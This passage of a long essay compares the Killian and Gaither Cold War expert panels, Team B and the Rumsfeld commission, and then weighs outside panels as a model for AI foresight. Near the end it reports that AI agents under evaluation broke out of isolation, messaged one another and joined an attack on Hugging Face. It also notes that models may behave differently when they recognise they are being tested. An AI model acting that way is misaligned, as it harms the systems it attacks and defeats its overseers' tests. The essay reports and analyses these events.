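If the Killian panel simply had wiser members, the two rosters ought to differ more than they do. Half of the eight-man steering committee of 1955 took part in the Gaither study, and its consultant, Sprague, became the Gaither panel's director. The attendance list in the State Department's minutes for March 1955 and the roster in the Gaither Report show most of the overlap:

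| | Killian panel | Gaither panel |
|---|---|---|
| James Killian | Director | Science Advisory Committee's subcommittee |
| James Fisk | Deputy director | Science Advisory Committee's subcommittee |
| James Baxter | Steering committee | Steering committee |
| James Doolittle | Steering committee | Advisory panel |
| Robert Sprague | Consultant | Director |
| Jerome Wiesner | Head of communications work | Joint head of active defence |
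| Brockway McMillan | Defence study | Project member |
| David Beckler and Vincent Ford | Staff | Staff |

Admiral Robert Carney also had a part in both, hearing the Killian briefing as chief of naval operations and advising the Gaither panel after he moved to Westinghouse.

The leadership changed between the two panels. Five of the Killian panel's eight leaders were physicists or inventors, and four of those five, including Land, are missing from the Gaither roster. Only three of the ten men on the Gaither steering committee came from laboratories or technical universities. The others included an economist, a McKinsey management consultant and the head of an electricity company, who were better equipped to estimate a programme's cost than to judge a camera.

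Snead, in *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report*, concludes that the Gaither panel's findings rested as much on its members' preconceptions as on the evidence. He may well be right, because the report agreed closely with what Nitze and the RAND analysts already thought. But Land had also made up his mind about reconnaissance aircraft before he joined the Killian panel, and within two years a flight over Leningrad had proved him right. Until about 1961, nobody could test the Gaither panel's belief that Soviet leaders were racing to build ICBMs.

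Sprague's record is the best test of this explanation because he spoke for both groups. In August 1955 he moved up the Killian panel's date for the end of American superiority, and in November 1957 he signed a report that put the danger in 1959. Both times he was speaking for colleagues who had just read alarming intelligence, and he moved the date in the wrong direction. Few people know about the earlier mistake because he made it in a secret meeting six months after the Killian panel reported.

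### A question with a price in it

Eisenhower had asked the scientists in 1954 how technology might reduce the danger of a surprise attack, a question they could answer with ideas. The Council asked the Gaither panel which defences would be most effective "in relation to their costs", which required a budget to answer.

The Killian panel did not have to estimate the total cost of its recommendations because the Council left the costing to the departments, so the Treasury never had a single figure to object to. The Gaither panel put the cost of its recommendations at $44 billion, which gave critics an easily remembered number to attack.

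The assignment helps to explain why the Gaither Report looked extravagant and the Killian Report did not, but it explains less about the missile forecast. The Gaither panel could have ranked shelters against air defence without naming a year in which SAC would become helpless. Gaither and his colleagues chose to study the bombers at Wohlstetter's suggestion, and for that they needed to know how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, which no one knew.

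### Secret intelligence and the shock of Sputnik

The Gaither panel made the worse forecast despite being better informed, so poor access to secrets cannot be the reason. Its steering committee told Eisenhower that sensitive intelligence some of the committee's members had seen had influenced the panel's final judgements. The Killian panel had worked before there were any U-2 photographs. The extra information probably didn't improve the Gaither forecast because it was about bombers and test ranges, while the forecast was about factories and intentions.

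Sputnik did not supply the panel's argument about vulnerable bombers, although it went up five weeks before Gaither's colleagues reported. RAND had finished its study of SAC in 1956, the panel's working groups were active by the summer of 1957, and Sprague saw LeMay's map in mid-September. According to Morton Halperin's *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* (1961), the columnist Stewart Alsop reported in August that the panel was attracting "top level" people, but doubted that anything solid would come of it "in the present national mood of complacency". Sputnik changed that mood, and it may also have made the panel readier to write 1959 where the intelligence agencies had recently written 1960 or 1961.

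The Killian panel also had its shocks. The Bison bomber appeared over Moscow in May 1954, two months before Eisenhower authorised the study, and a second bomber scare in 1955 preceded Sprague's revised date. Outside panels generally meet because of a recent scare, so the presence of one can hardly distinguish good panels from bad.

Timing affects how a report is used. Halperin compares the Gaither Report with NSC 68, the paper that Nitze and others wrote in 1950 to argue for a large military build-up. Like the Gaither panel, its drafters disregarded the president's budget ceiling. After North Korea invaded the South, Truman adopted the paper as the rationale for the spending that followed. Halperin suggests the Gaither Report might have played the same role if Sputnik had led to a decision to raise the defence budget substantially.

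NSC 68 had also named a critical year, 1954, because the Soviet Union was expected to have about 200 atomic bombs by then. That year passed without a Soviet attack, yet historians usually remember NSC 68 as a blueprint for rearmament, so a wrong date evidently does not ruin a report's reputation by itself.

### Inventing and reviewing

The Gaither steering committee decided early to review other people's studies rather than attempt inventions, and Halperin traced ideas in the resulting report to earlier work. He found that RAND had influenced the proposals for SAC and that the civil defence analysis reflected the ideas of Herman Kahn, another RAND analyst. Citing a book by the former Army chief of staff Maxwell Taylor, he also noted that the Joint Chiefs and the Council had often discussed most of the panel's strategic ideas before.

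Much the same applies to the Killian panel, which adopted an aircraft from Lockheed and a missile from the Air Force. Both steering committees also met in the mornings to hear what their working groups had found. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Sprague recalled that Land raised the idea of a high-altitude spy plane at one of the Killian panel's meetings, where the others approved it enthusiastically. Land's group had then found engineers to make the idea work. The Gaither panel's working groups were set up to compare programmes, and none of them brought a discarded design to the morning meetings in 1957.

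A rule against invention prevented the Gaither panel from producing its own U-2. The rule did not cause the panel's false forecast or prevent its most useful finding, which four members made by reading take-off times on a map in Omaha. Both panels gained more from inspection than from invention or review. When the Killian panel speculated about new machines, it was right about submarines but wrong about nuclear-powered bombers.

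### What the president was ready to hear

Eisenhower's dealings with Killian were unusually easy. On the morning of 17 March 1955, before the main briefing, Killian and Land met the president and a dozen officials in his office to discuss intelligence and covert work. At the briefing, Killian told the full Council that every agency's support had been "generous and complete", and that the panel had a duty to keep the relationship confidential. When Eisenhower asked whether the panel had found anything wrong with how he had allowed the military to deploy atomic weapons, Killian answered that the arrangements were first-rate. Eisenhower proposed a continuing panel, with scientists well represented, to advise on what the public should hear about nuclear weapons.

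Sprague's private meeting in November 1957 went differently, at least as he remembered it. He had fifteen minutes to tell Eisenhower that the country could not carry out its policy if the Soviet Union attacked by surprise. The service chiefs stood along the wall. When he finished, nobody asked a question, and he sat for a minute or more with sweat running down his face before he asked permission to leave. He thought nobody spoke because subordinates were reluctant to tell the boss he was wrong.

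His memory should be treated with some caution, because he also told the interviewer that within a week SAC was keeping a third of its planes in the air around the clock. The Pentagon's figures for January 1958 show a tenth of the bombers on alert, and on the ground. But the contrast with 1955 is believable, because Killian had brought Eisenhower opportunities, while Sprague told him of a failure in the service he relied on most.

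The panels' different reputations had more to do with who controlled what the public learned afterwards than with how much Eisenhower trusted them. Trust did not decide how much advice he took, and he accepted, at least in part, most of what the Gaither panel proposed for SAC. The members of the 1955 panel kept quiet, and most of their proposals stayed secret for years. Sprague blamed the Gaither Report leak on Foster and Nitze, and feared that no president would use such a committee again. Halperin thought the leaks came from the administration as well as from the panel, and he recorded that Gaither himself told reporters such reports were never made public.

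Rumour then did the panel more harm than its report could have. On 20 December 1957 Arthur Krock of *The New York Times* inferred that the panel had recommended striking first and that Eisenhower was hiding the report for that reason. He withdrew the claim two days later. In March 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower that the panel had advanced the idea of a "preventive war" against the Soviet Union, and almost no one outside the government could show that he was wrong.

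Killian's standing meanwhile rose when he became Eisenhower's science adviser. In January 1958, according to the minutes held by ICAAD, he set out for the Council the decisions that the Gaither Report required. Richard Damms, in *Scientists and Statesmen*, dates the full influence of Eisenhower's science advisers to the months and years after Sputnik. That influence improved the reputation of the 1955 panel, which Killian had chaired.

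### Advice that needs a forecast, and advice that doesn't

Another explanation is based on what the panels advised Eisenhower to do, rather than on their members or circumstances. Better reconnaissance is useful whether the threat turns out to be large or small, while spending $44 billion by 1963 to meet a particular threat is useful only if that threat arrives. On this view, the Killian panel looks wise because its best advice could be useful even though its estimates were bad.

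Suppose a president thinks there is an even chance that the Soviet Union will soon have a large missile force, and that without more evidence he would spend $10 billion on missiles to match it. If he can find out through reconnaissance before he commits the money, he saves $10 billion half the time, or $5 billion on average. That is far more than the $22 million Land's group expected the U-2 to cost.

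The value of reconnaissance depends mainly on whether its answers come in time. Photographs could not settle the missile question for some years, and a country that waited for them might end up two or three years behind in radars, silos and submarines. Reconnaissance is a good substitute for purchases that a government can speed up later, such as more of a missile already in production, but a poor one for things that take four or five years to build.

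Aerial reconnaissance could also damage diplomacy. When Soviet crews shot down a U-2 in May 1960, Nikita Khrushchev used the incident to break up a summit with Eisenhower in Paris.

The explanation works well for single recommendations. It works less well for whole panels, because each gave advice of both kinds:

| Recommendation | Panel | Worth having if the Soviet missile force stayed small? |
|---|---|---|
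| Spy plane | Killian | Yes, to find out that it was small |
| Top priority for the ICBM | Killian | Yes, though with less urgency |
| Faster work on nuclear-powered bombers | Killian | No, and no use against a large force either |
| More bombers on alert, at more bases | Gaither | Yes, because Soviet bombers were already a danger |
| More Polaris submarines, sooner | Gaither | Yes |
| Hard intelligence, even at some risk | Gaither | Yes |
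| Fallout shelters for everyone | Gaither | Only if a nuclear war was likely enough |
| 600 ICBMs by mid-1963 | Gaither | No |

Four or five of these items, drawn from both reports, would have been sound in either case. The $44 billion depended on more than one forecast. The case for the missile build-up depended on the number of Soviet missiles, while the case for shelters, the largest single expense, depended on the chance of war. On the panel's own figures, shelters costing $25 billion might save 50 million lives, or $500 a life if war is certain. If the chance of war during the shelters' useful life is one in a hundred, the cost rises to $50,000 per expected life saved. The panel never estimated that chance, so a president could not work out the expected cost per life.

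Shelters could have been worth buying even though no war came, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. George Runkle, an Army historian writing in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, uses the insurance comparison to criticize the panel. He asks whether anyone would pay nearly a tenth of their income for five years for an untested policy against a falling satellite. He accepts that military planners have to study worst cases, but he faults the panel for paying little attention to more likely wars like the one in Korea, the kind the country later fought in Vietnam while also paying for deterrence.

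Zuoyue Wang's history of the President's Science Advisory Committee, *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008), argues that its scientists were most valuable as sceptics who told presidents what technology could not do. By this different standard the Killian panel of 1955 was ordinary, because its members were enthusiasts for technology. The scepticism came later, when Killian's office told Eisenhower that the Army's missile defence could not protect SAC in time.

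### What hindsight adds

A sceptic can go further and say that the Killian panel was lucky in what people remembered. Accounts of the panel mention the spy plane, although it was not in the written report, but people have largely forgotten the seaplanes. The panel also raised the same false alarm as the Gaither panel, since its timetable put the end of American superiority between 1958 and 1960. In Killian's own extract, the danger of "possible defeat" might begin in 1958, a year earlier than the Gaither panel's date.

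This criticism is largely fair about the forecast but less fair about the advice. The Killian panel could not have known in 1954 that the U-2 would become famous, and Land and Killian had to win over a reluctant CIA director to get it built. The panel also worded its forecast conditionally, which made it much harder to prove wrong than the Gaither panel's claim that the Soviets would "probably" have a missile force in a particular year.

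Hindsight can also make the Gaither panel look more accurate than it was. Runkle credits it with foreseeing two dangerous periods, which he matches to the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1961 and 1963 and to the Middle East war of 1973. The dates fit loosely, but the panel expected different causes. It feared a Soviet Union with so many ICBMs that it might strike first. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, in part because he had so few ICBMs that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

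Sprague's defence in 1986 had the same weakness. He told the interviewer that the panel had expected American and Soviet forces to reach a rough balance in 1972, and that this had proved "very accurate". The published timetable contains no such date. Its final period, which begins between 1970 and 1975, is one of extreme instability, and the body of the report warned that Soviet military spending might be double the American figure by 1967.

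He also thought the U-2 was the reason the missile forecast proved wrong. In his view, Soviet leaders realised that the Americans could see their launch sites and stopped building missiles for about two years, until they could put them underground. If so, the Killian panel's best idea would have prevented what the Gaither panel most feared, and neither panel would have been mistaken. But the timing doesn't fit, because the next Soviet ICBM, known in the West as the SS-7, entered service on open launch pads in 1961, and silos came later. The clumsiness of the SS-6 is enough to explain the pause.

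The Killian and Gaither reports are a small, selected sample, and writers pick them out because they make a good pair. Halperin lists eight well-known outside groups that advised Truman or Eisenhower on security, and says that others worked without the public ever hearing of them. Thomas Finletter's commission on air power reported in January 1948, under the title *Survival in the Air Age*, that the country should be ready for a possible atomic attack by the start of 1953. No attack came then either, but few people now call Finletter's report a false alarm or mention it at all.

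### Two later panels

An explanation drawn from two cases should be tested on others. The obvious candidates are Team B, a group of outsiders who challenged the CIA's view of the Soviet Union in 1976, and the commission under Donald Rumsfeld that studied missile threats from smaller countries in 1998. Both assessed the weapons of secretive opponents and had access to secret intelligence.

| | Killian, 1955 | Gaither, 1957 | Team B, 1976 | Rumsfeld, 1998 |
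|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | The president | The NSC | The president's intelligence advisers | Congress |
| Task | Reduce the danger of surprise attack | Compare defences | Challenge an official estimate | Reassess an official estimate |
| Members | Mostly scientists | Mixed professions | Critics of the estimate | Mixed views, nominated by both parties |
| Shock | Soviet bomber and hydrogen bomb, before | Sputnik, five weeks before | None | North Korean rocket, six weeks after |
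| Main forecast | Danger from 1958–60 if Soviet forces outpaced American protection | A significant Soviet ICBM force by 1959 | Soviet leaders may expect superiority within ten years | North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States about five years after deciding to |
| Outcome | Danger did not arrive | 4 launchers in mid-1960 | Soviet weapons purchases levelled off | First North Korean ICBM test in 2017, none by Iran in 25 years |

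Team B began as a reaction to the charge that the intelligence agencies had spent years forecasting too few Soviet missiles, the opposite of the missile gap error. Albert Wohlstetter made this argument in articles published in 1974. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, successor to the board whose first chairman was Killian, then asked for a competition in which outsiders would use the same evidence as the CIA's analysts. William Colby, the agency's director, refused. His successor, George Bush, agreed in the spring of 1976, a few weeks after Proxmire's committee had reprinted the Gaither Report.

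There were three outside teams, and the one people mean by "Team B" studied Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had worked on the Gaither Report nineteen years earlier, and a young official named Paul Wolfowitz. The organisers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did.

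Pipes and his colleagues wrote that the agencies had misunderstood Soviet motives and therefore underestimated the threat. They put much of the blame on analysts' reliance on "hard data", meaning evidence from satellites and other technical sources, over what Soviet officers wrote about war. Both of Eisenhower's panels had wanted more hard facts. Team B complained that analysts now had plenty but interpreted them as if Soviet generals thought like American ones.

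That was a reasonable point about interpretation, but it led the team to treat missing evidence as a sign of danger. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official, examined the report after its release in a 1993 article, *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment*. She writes that the team found no sign that the Soviet Union had put into service a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and suggested that it might have done so without American intelligence noticing. The team also expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, and Cahn gives the actual number that year as 235.

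Team B's larger judgement fared no better in the short run. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, the year Team B reported. The team's defenders point out that Soviet plans for a war in Europe, found in the archives of former Soviet allies, assumed early and heavy use of nuclear weapons. The plans support Team B's view of how Soviet officers planned to fight, but they do not show that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war. Retired Soviet officials who spoke to American researchers in the early 1990s mostly denied that the leaders had expected this.

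Team B overestimated the Soviet Union even though its members had full access to secret evidence, no Sputnik had just gone up, and they proposed no large, costly programme. This weakens explanations of the Gaither panel's errors that rest on those factors. Like the Gaither panel, Team B reasoned from what an opponent might be able or willing to do, with little that could have shown its members they were wrong. The choice of members matters more for Team B than for the 1957 panel. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the organisers had drawn the team from one end of the range of opinion, so its conclusions were no surprise.

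Team B's members also behaved like some of Gaither's. The press reported the team's conclusions before the end of 1976, and that November Nitze helped launch the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher defence spending. Many of the campaign's supporters remember Team B as a necessary correction, while its opponents remember Team B as another false alarm like the missile gap.

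Rumsfeld's commission had a better-balanced membership. Congress created it in 1996, after many Republicans had rejected a November 1995 intelligence estimate. The agencies had judged that within fifteen years no country other than the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. The commission's nine members included Wolfowitz and the former CIA director James Woolsey, but also Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long opposed national missile defence. They reported unanimously on 15 July 1998.

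The commission found that North Korea or Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within about ten. American officials might not know about the decision for several of those years. Such countries could buy foreign help, hide their work and accept missiles that were less accurate and less thoroughly tested than American or Soviet ones, so analysts who waited for a long series of flight tests would recognize the threat too late.

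On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but its third stage surprised American analysts. This launch came just after Rumsfeld's report and made the forecast seem brilliant, whereas the Gaither report had followed an impressive rocket launch that made its forecast seem obvious. Neither launch was much evidence of when the country responsible would have missiles in service.

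North Korea first tested a missile with intercontinental range in July 2017, nineteen years after the report. Iran put a satellite into orbit in 2009 but had still not tested an ICBM 25 years after the commission's warning. The commission can argue that neither result refutes its forecast, because its five years began when a government decided to acquire an ICBM, and nobody knew when, or whether, either government had done so. The Killian panel's warning about 1958 had the same form. Conditional forecasts let forecasters be honest about what they do not know, but they are very hard to prove wrong, and readers tend to forget the condition and remember only the number.

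Many did so in 1998. Supporters of missile defence cited the report as proof that the country needed interceptors soon, and Garwin protested publicly that the commission had not recommended that. In a 1999 estimate, the agencies gave more prominence to what each country could build, alongside what it would probably build. Some of the analysts objected that this gave the extreme cases more credence than they deserved. Thomas Gates had faced the same question about Soviet missiles in 1960.

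The United States installed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, thirteen years before North Korea had a missile for them to stop. An advocate of building defenses early could call that prudent, since the system took years to build and still missed in nearly half of its tests. The 1995 estimate, which Congress had created the commission to challenge, covered the period up to November 2010. By then North Korea had tried twice to fly a rocket of the necessary size, in 2006 and 2009, and failed both times.

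## Are outside expert panels a good model for foresight about AI?

Few people seem to have proposed an AI panel modelled on Killian's, and the closest American imitation is based on a different study from the same years. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with 15 members and $10 million. According to AIwire's *U.S. Moves to Get AI House in Order* (2019), congressional committees, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department chose the members, who included senior technology executives. The chairman was Eric Schmidt, who had run Google.

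The commission reported in March 2021. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, it called China the first challenger to American technological dominance since the Second World War and asked for $40 billion as a "modest down payment". The $44 billion the Gaither panel proposed would have been more than $400 billion in 2021 prices. When the commission closed that October, Schmidt used his own money to keep its team together, as Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*. The new body, the Special Competitive Studies Project, took its name and model from Nelson Rockefeller's Special Studies Project, which had issued the second warning of January 1958. Like Foster and Nitze, the commission's people kept campaigning after they had reported, but their 756-page report was already public, whereas the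 Gaither report had become known through a leak.

In November 2024 another congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went further. Its top recommendation was a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, according to The Washington Times (2024). The wish to build it first resembles the Killian panel's case for the ICBM. But nobody knows what artificial general intelligence would do once built, whereas engineers in 1955 knew what an ICBM would do.

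### The missile gap as a warning

Other writers use the missile gap to argue against this kind of advice. The commentary *Do We Have an AI Gap* recalls that officials used a supposed Soviet lead to rally the public and justify large budgets, and that the money was spent before historians questioned the lead. It asks whether talk of an "AI gap" with China repeats this pattern. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which concerns new arms races in general, goes further. It argues that the American rush to build ICBMs was unnecessary and hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning.

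The history behind the second argument needs some correction. The article relies on Daniel Ellsberg, the former RAND analyst, for the claim that the 1961 intelligence estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The September 1961 estimate was 10 to 25, and later evidence supports the figure of four. The American ICBM also did not depend on the missile gap, since the Killian panel had wanted it whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead.

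The missile gap shows that a feared lead can be imaginary, but whether China's progress in AI is exaggerated depends on the evidence about China. In their March 2026 assessment, the US intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI and said that it aims to lead the world by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The 2030 goal is an ambition, but the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives some measurements. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, and Chinese institutions produced 35.

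Outsiders can also test many Chinese models directly, because companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Gaither panel had no Soviet missile to test in 1957. Outsiders still cannot see what Chinese firms have not released or what the Chinese army does with AI.

An older American proposal came closer to Killian's method. In 2003 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked the National Academies for help in spotting foreign technology that might surprise the armed forces. The National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) found that commercial firms were now driving much of the technology that mattered to the military. It recommended a standing committee of outsiders, because the committee that wrote the report had not had time in one year to learn how the warning office worked. It also suggested confidential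 talks with industry researchers, who could share what they saw without exposing their employers' secrets.

### The advisory bodies of late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* began at a government summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. About a hundred researchers write it under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and some thirty governments nominate advisers. Britain's science department, DSIT, said in its *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that countries had never before worked together on a shared scientific account of the subject. The encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report* lists a first full edition in January 2025, an update that October and a second edition on 3 February 2026.

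The report reviews published research, has no privileged access to unreleased models, and leaves policy to governments. Its first full edition said that future AI progress might be anything from slow to extremely rapid. That was honest, but no outcome could have proved it wrong, and a government could not have planned around it.

The UN panel has a similar task and a more formal mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years, to synthesise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The mandate excludes military AI, so the panel could not take up the questions Eisenhower put to his panels. Its co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

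The UN's AI panel works fast by the standards of such bodies. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, about 17 weeks later, while the Killian panel took about twenty weeks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares it with the UN's climate panel, whose assessments take six to seven years partly because governments review the drafts. Governments do not approve the AI panel's findings, but its members set their own limit on what to include. Ressa said that they included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

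A rule like that filters out false alarms, and it would probably have kept Period B out of the Gaither Report. It might also have excluded the U-2, which only a few people backed at first, against the Air Force's judgement. The UN panel names seven areas, including AI's effect on jobs and its use in making biological weapons, where the evidence does not yet support confident conclusions. The Gaither panel was much less consistent about stating the limits of its evidence.

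Government testing institutes measure what AI models can do, so they are more like the camera in the U-2 than the panel that asked for it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both employ technical staff who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computers. Late in 2024 they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But they work by agreement with the developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

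### Promises of outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories that build the most advanced models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* lists this proposal among the ideas of that summer. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

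An embedded evaluator could see far more than a UN expert can, but it is less clear whom the evaluators and auditors would tell. A financial auditor works for the company it examines, but the law requires the company to publish the result, and no such law backs the accord.

Trump then set up a task force he calls the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders are officials, so it is not an outside panel. But at its first meeting, in mid-October, it commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). That council is the closest current equivalent of the committee that both of Eisenhower's panels sat under. President Nixon abolished the old committee in 1973, and President George H. W. Bush founded the present one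 in 1990.

The council is to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and the control of models. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, will lead a risk study, presumably the same one. The task force has 120 days, so its report is due in February 2027. Its members will also consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

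| Body | Who receives its work | Members | Access to secrets or unreleased models | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killian panel | The president | 42 scientists and engineers | Unrestricted for American programmes | Forecast and recommendations |
| Gaither panel | The president and NSC | More than 90 people of mixed professions | Some saw the most sensitive intelligence | Forecast, recommendations and costs |
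| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments and the public | About 100 researchers | None of its own | Review of evidence |
| UN panel | UN member states and the public | 40 experts from 37 countries | None of its own | Review of evidence |
| Testing institutes | Their own governments | Government staff | By agreement with developers | Measurements |
| Embedded evaluators and auditors | Unsettled | Outside organisations | Yes, if the companies keep their promises | Measurements |
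| US science council's study | The president, through the task force | Outside advisers | Unsettled | Assessment of risks for the task force |

The Killian panel's members could look at any American programme, and they worked for Eisenhower, who would make the decisions, and recommended what he should do. With AI, inspection and advice to governments are now separate. The people best placed to inspect a new model need its developer's permission, and the independent panels that report to governments mostly read published papers.

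### How well have experts forecast AI?

Early AI researchers expected too much. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Outside reviewers were more sceptical. An American committee under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories reported in 1966 that it saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and in 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill was almost as discouraging about AI in general. Both were broadly right about the next ten years. Governments cut research funding after both reports, and the methods that eventually worked came much later.

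In 2001 a CIA-sponsored panel listed the technologies it thought likely to matter to national security by 2015. Its top group included wireless communications and "image understanding". Both were good choices, since smartphones spread from 2007 and computers became much better at recognising pictures after 2012. The panel left multilingual voice recognition out of its three main groups, but by 2015 people were talking to their phones in dozens of languages. The list also contained gene therapy, cloned organisms and a new space shuttle. The National Research Council committee that reprinted the list in 2005 remarked that such lists are easy to make, but that picking out the few technologies that will change everything is much harder.

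The best recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In a 2022 tournament, it asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, about several AI tests. On the four questions it could score by 2025, the specialists had given an average probability of about 25 per cent to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. The specialists gave about a 9 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened, and the superforecasters gave about 2 per cent. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

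The UN panel reports that AI test scores have risen quickly. Top scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be difficult for AI, they rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

American analysts in the 1950s made both this mistake and the Gaither error, which looks like its opposite. They underestimated what Soviet engineers could achieve once and overestimated what the Soviet government would build in quantity. A benchmark score resembles a first successful launch. It shows that a system can do something, but it is weak evidence of how many people will use the system or what will change when they do.

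The evidence on AI's effects is more mixed than the evidence on its test scores. The UN panel cites an American study that found a relative decline of about 15 per cent in the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, and a Danish one that found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. An expert who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in 2022 could still overestimate its effect on the economy in 2030. So the institute's finding is a good reason to raise forecasts of test scores, but a weaker reason to believe the most dramatic forecasts of AI's effects on the world.

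Reporting only the median forecast leaves out the minority who expected a gold medal early. The intelligence estimates of 1960, by contrast, had so many dissenting footnotes that a reader could find support for almost any number. A panel could publish the full range of its members' forecasts, with the reasons for the extremes, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Neither of Eisenhower's panels did this, and the UN panel does not make forecasts of that kind.

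### Where the comparison fails

Eisenhower could order the Air Force to open its files, but the most capable AI systems belong to private companies, which produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025, by the UN panel's count. Companies also held secrets in the 1950s. Lockheed, for example, designed the U-2, but it was trying to sell its aircraft to the government and so had a strong reason to show the drawings. An AI company can sell to the whole world and may lose by revealing a weakness to a panel.

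In the 1950s Washington could speed up American protection but could not slow Soviet weapons. With AI, part of the danger comes from companies at home, and the same few companies largely control both the growth of the systems' abilities and the work on safeguards. A government that feared safeguards were falling behind could therefore try to slow the growth in abilities.

This makes a false alarm about a rival more harmful than it was in 1957. If Eisenhower had bought 600 ICBMs to match a Soviet force that did not exist, the main loss would have been money, though the arms race would also have sped up. A government that rushed its AI companies to close an imaginary gap with China would also give them less time to find out whether their systems are safe. Advice to race conflicts with advice to be careful, and a panel that studies only the danger of falling behind or only the danger of unsafe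 AI will tend to make the other worse.

Satellites can photograph large data centres, but not what a model can do, and inferring what a company will build from its computing power repeats the factory-counting of 1957. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several problems with testing the models themselves. A model may have seen the answers during training. It may score so close to full marks that the test can't distinguish a good system from a better one. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

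The Killian panel's test for hoaxes began by asking what the other side knew about American intelligence methods. The same approach suits AI testing well, since a tester can ask what the system could have learned about the test. Evaluators already keep some test questions private for this reason. As in 1955, knowing what the other side could have learned only limits how misleading the evidence could be.

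Records of what AI systems have done outside tests are probably the nearest equivalent to an aerial photograph. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, broke into the computers of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Investigators could count these, but the event had already happened, in one company's system, and they had that company's cooperation.

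The attack came ten days after the UN panel published its preliminary report. The panel had written that AI systems violated safety instructions in laboratory settings, and that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating. On 21 September it published a short brief on the incident, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems would stay controllable. The Gaither panel, a month after Sputnik, had been much less careful. However, such briefs get less scrutiny than the annual report does.

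AI changes fast enough to be a problem even for a quick panel. According to a study the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The Killian panel started work in September 1954, and the National Security Council decided on most of its advice eleven months later. If a panel followed that schedule today, leading systems would be able to do tasks three to seven times as long by the time of the decision. Advice to inspect every new model before release would still apply after advice about a particular model had gone out of date, and the Killian panel's best proposals were durable in the same way.

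### Arguments over an AI panel

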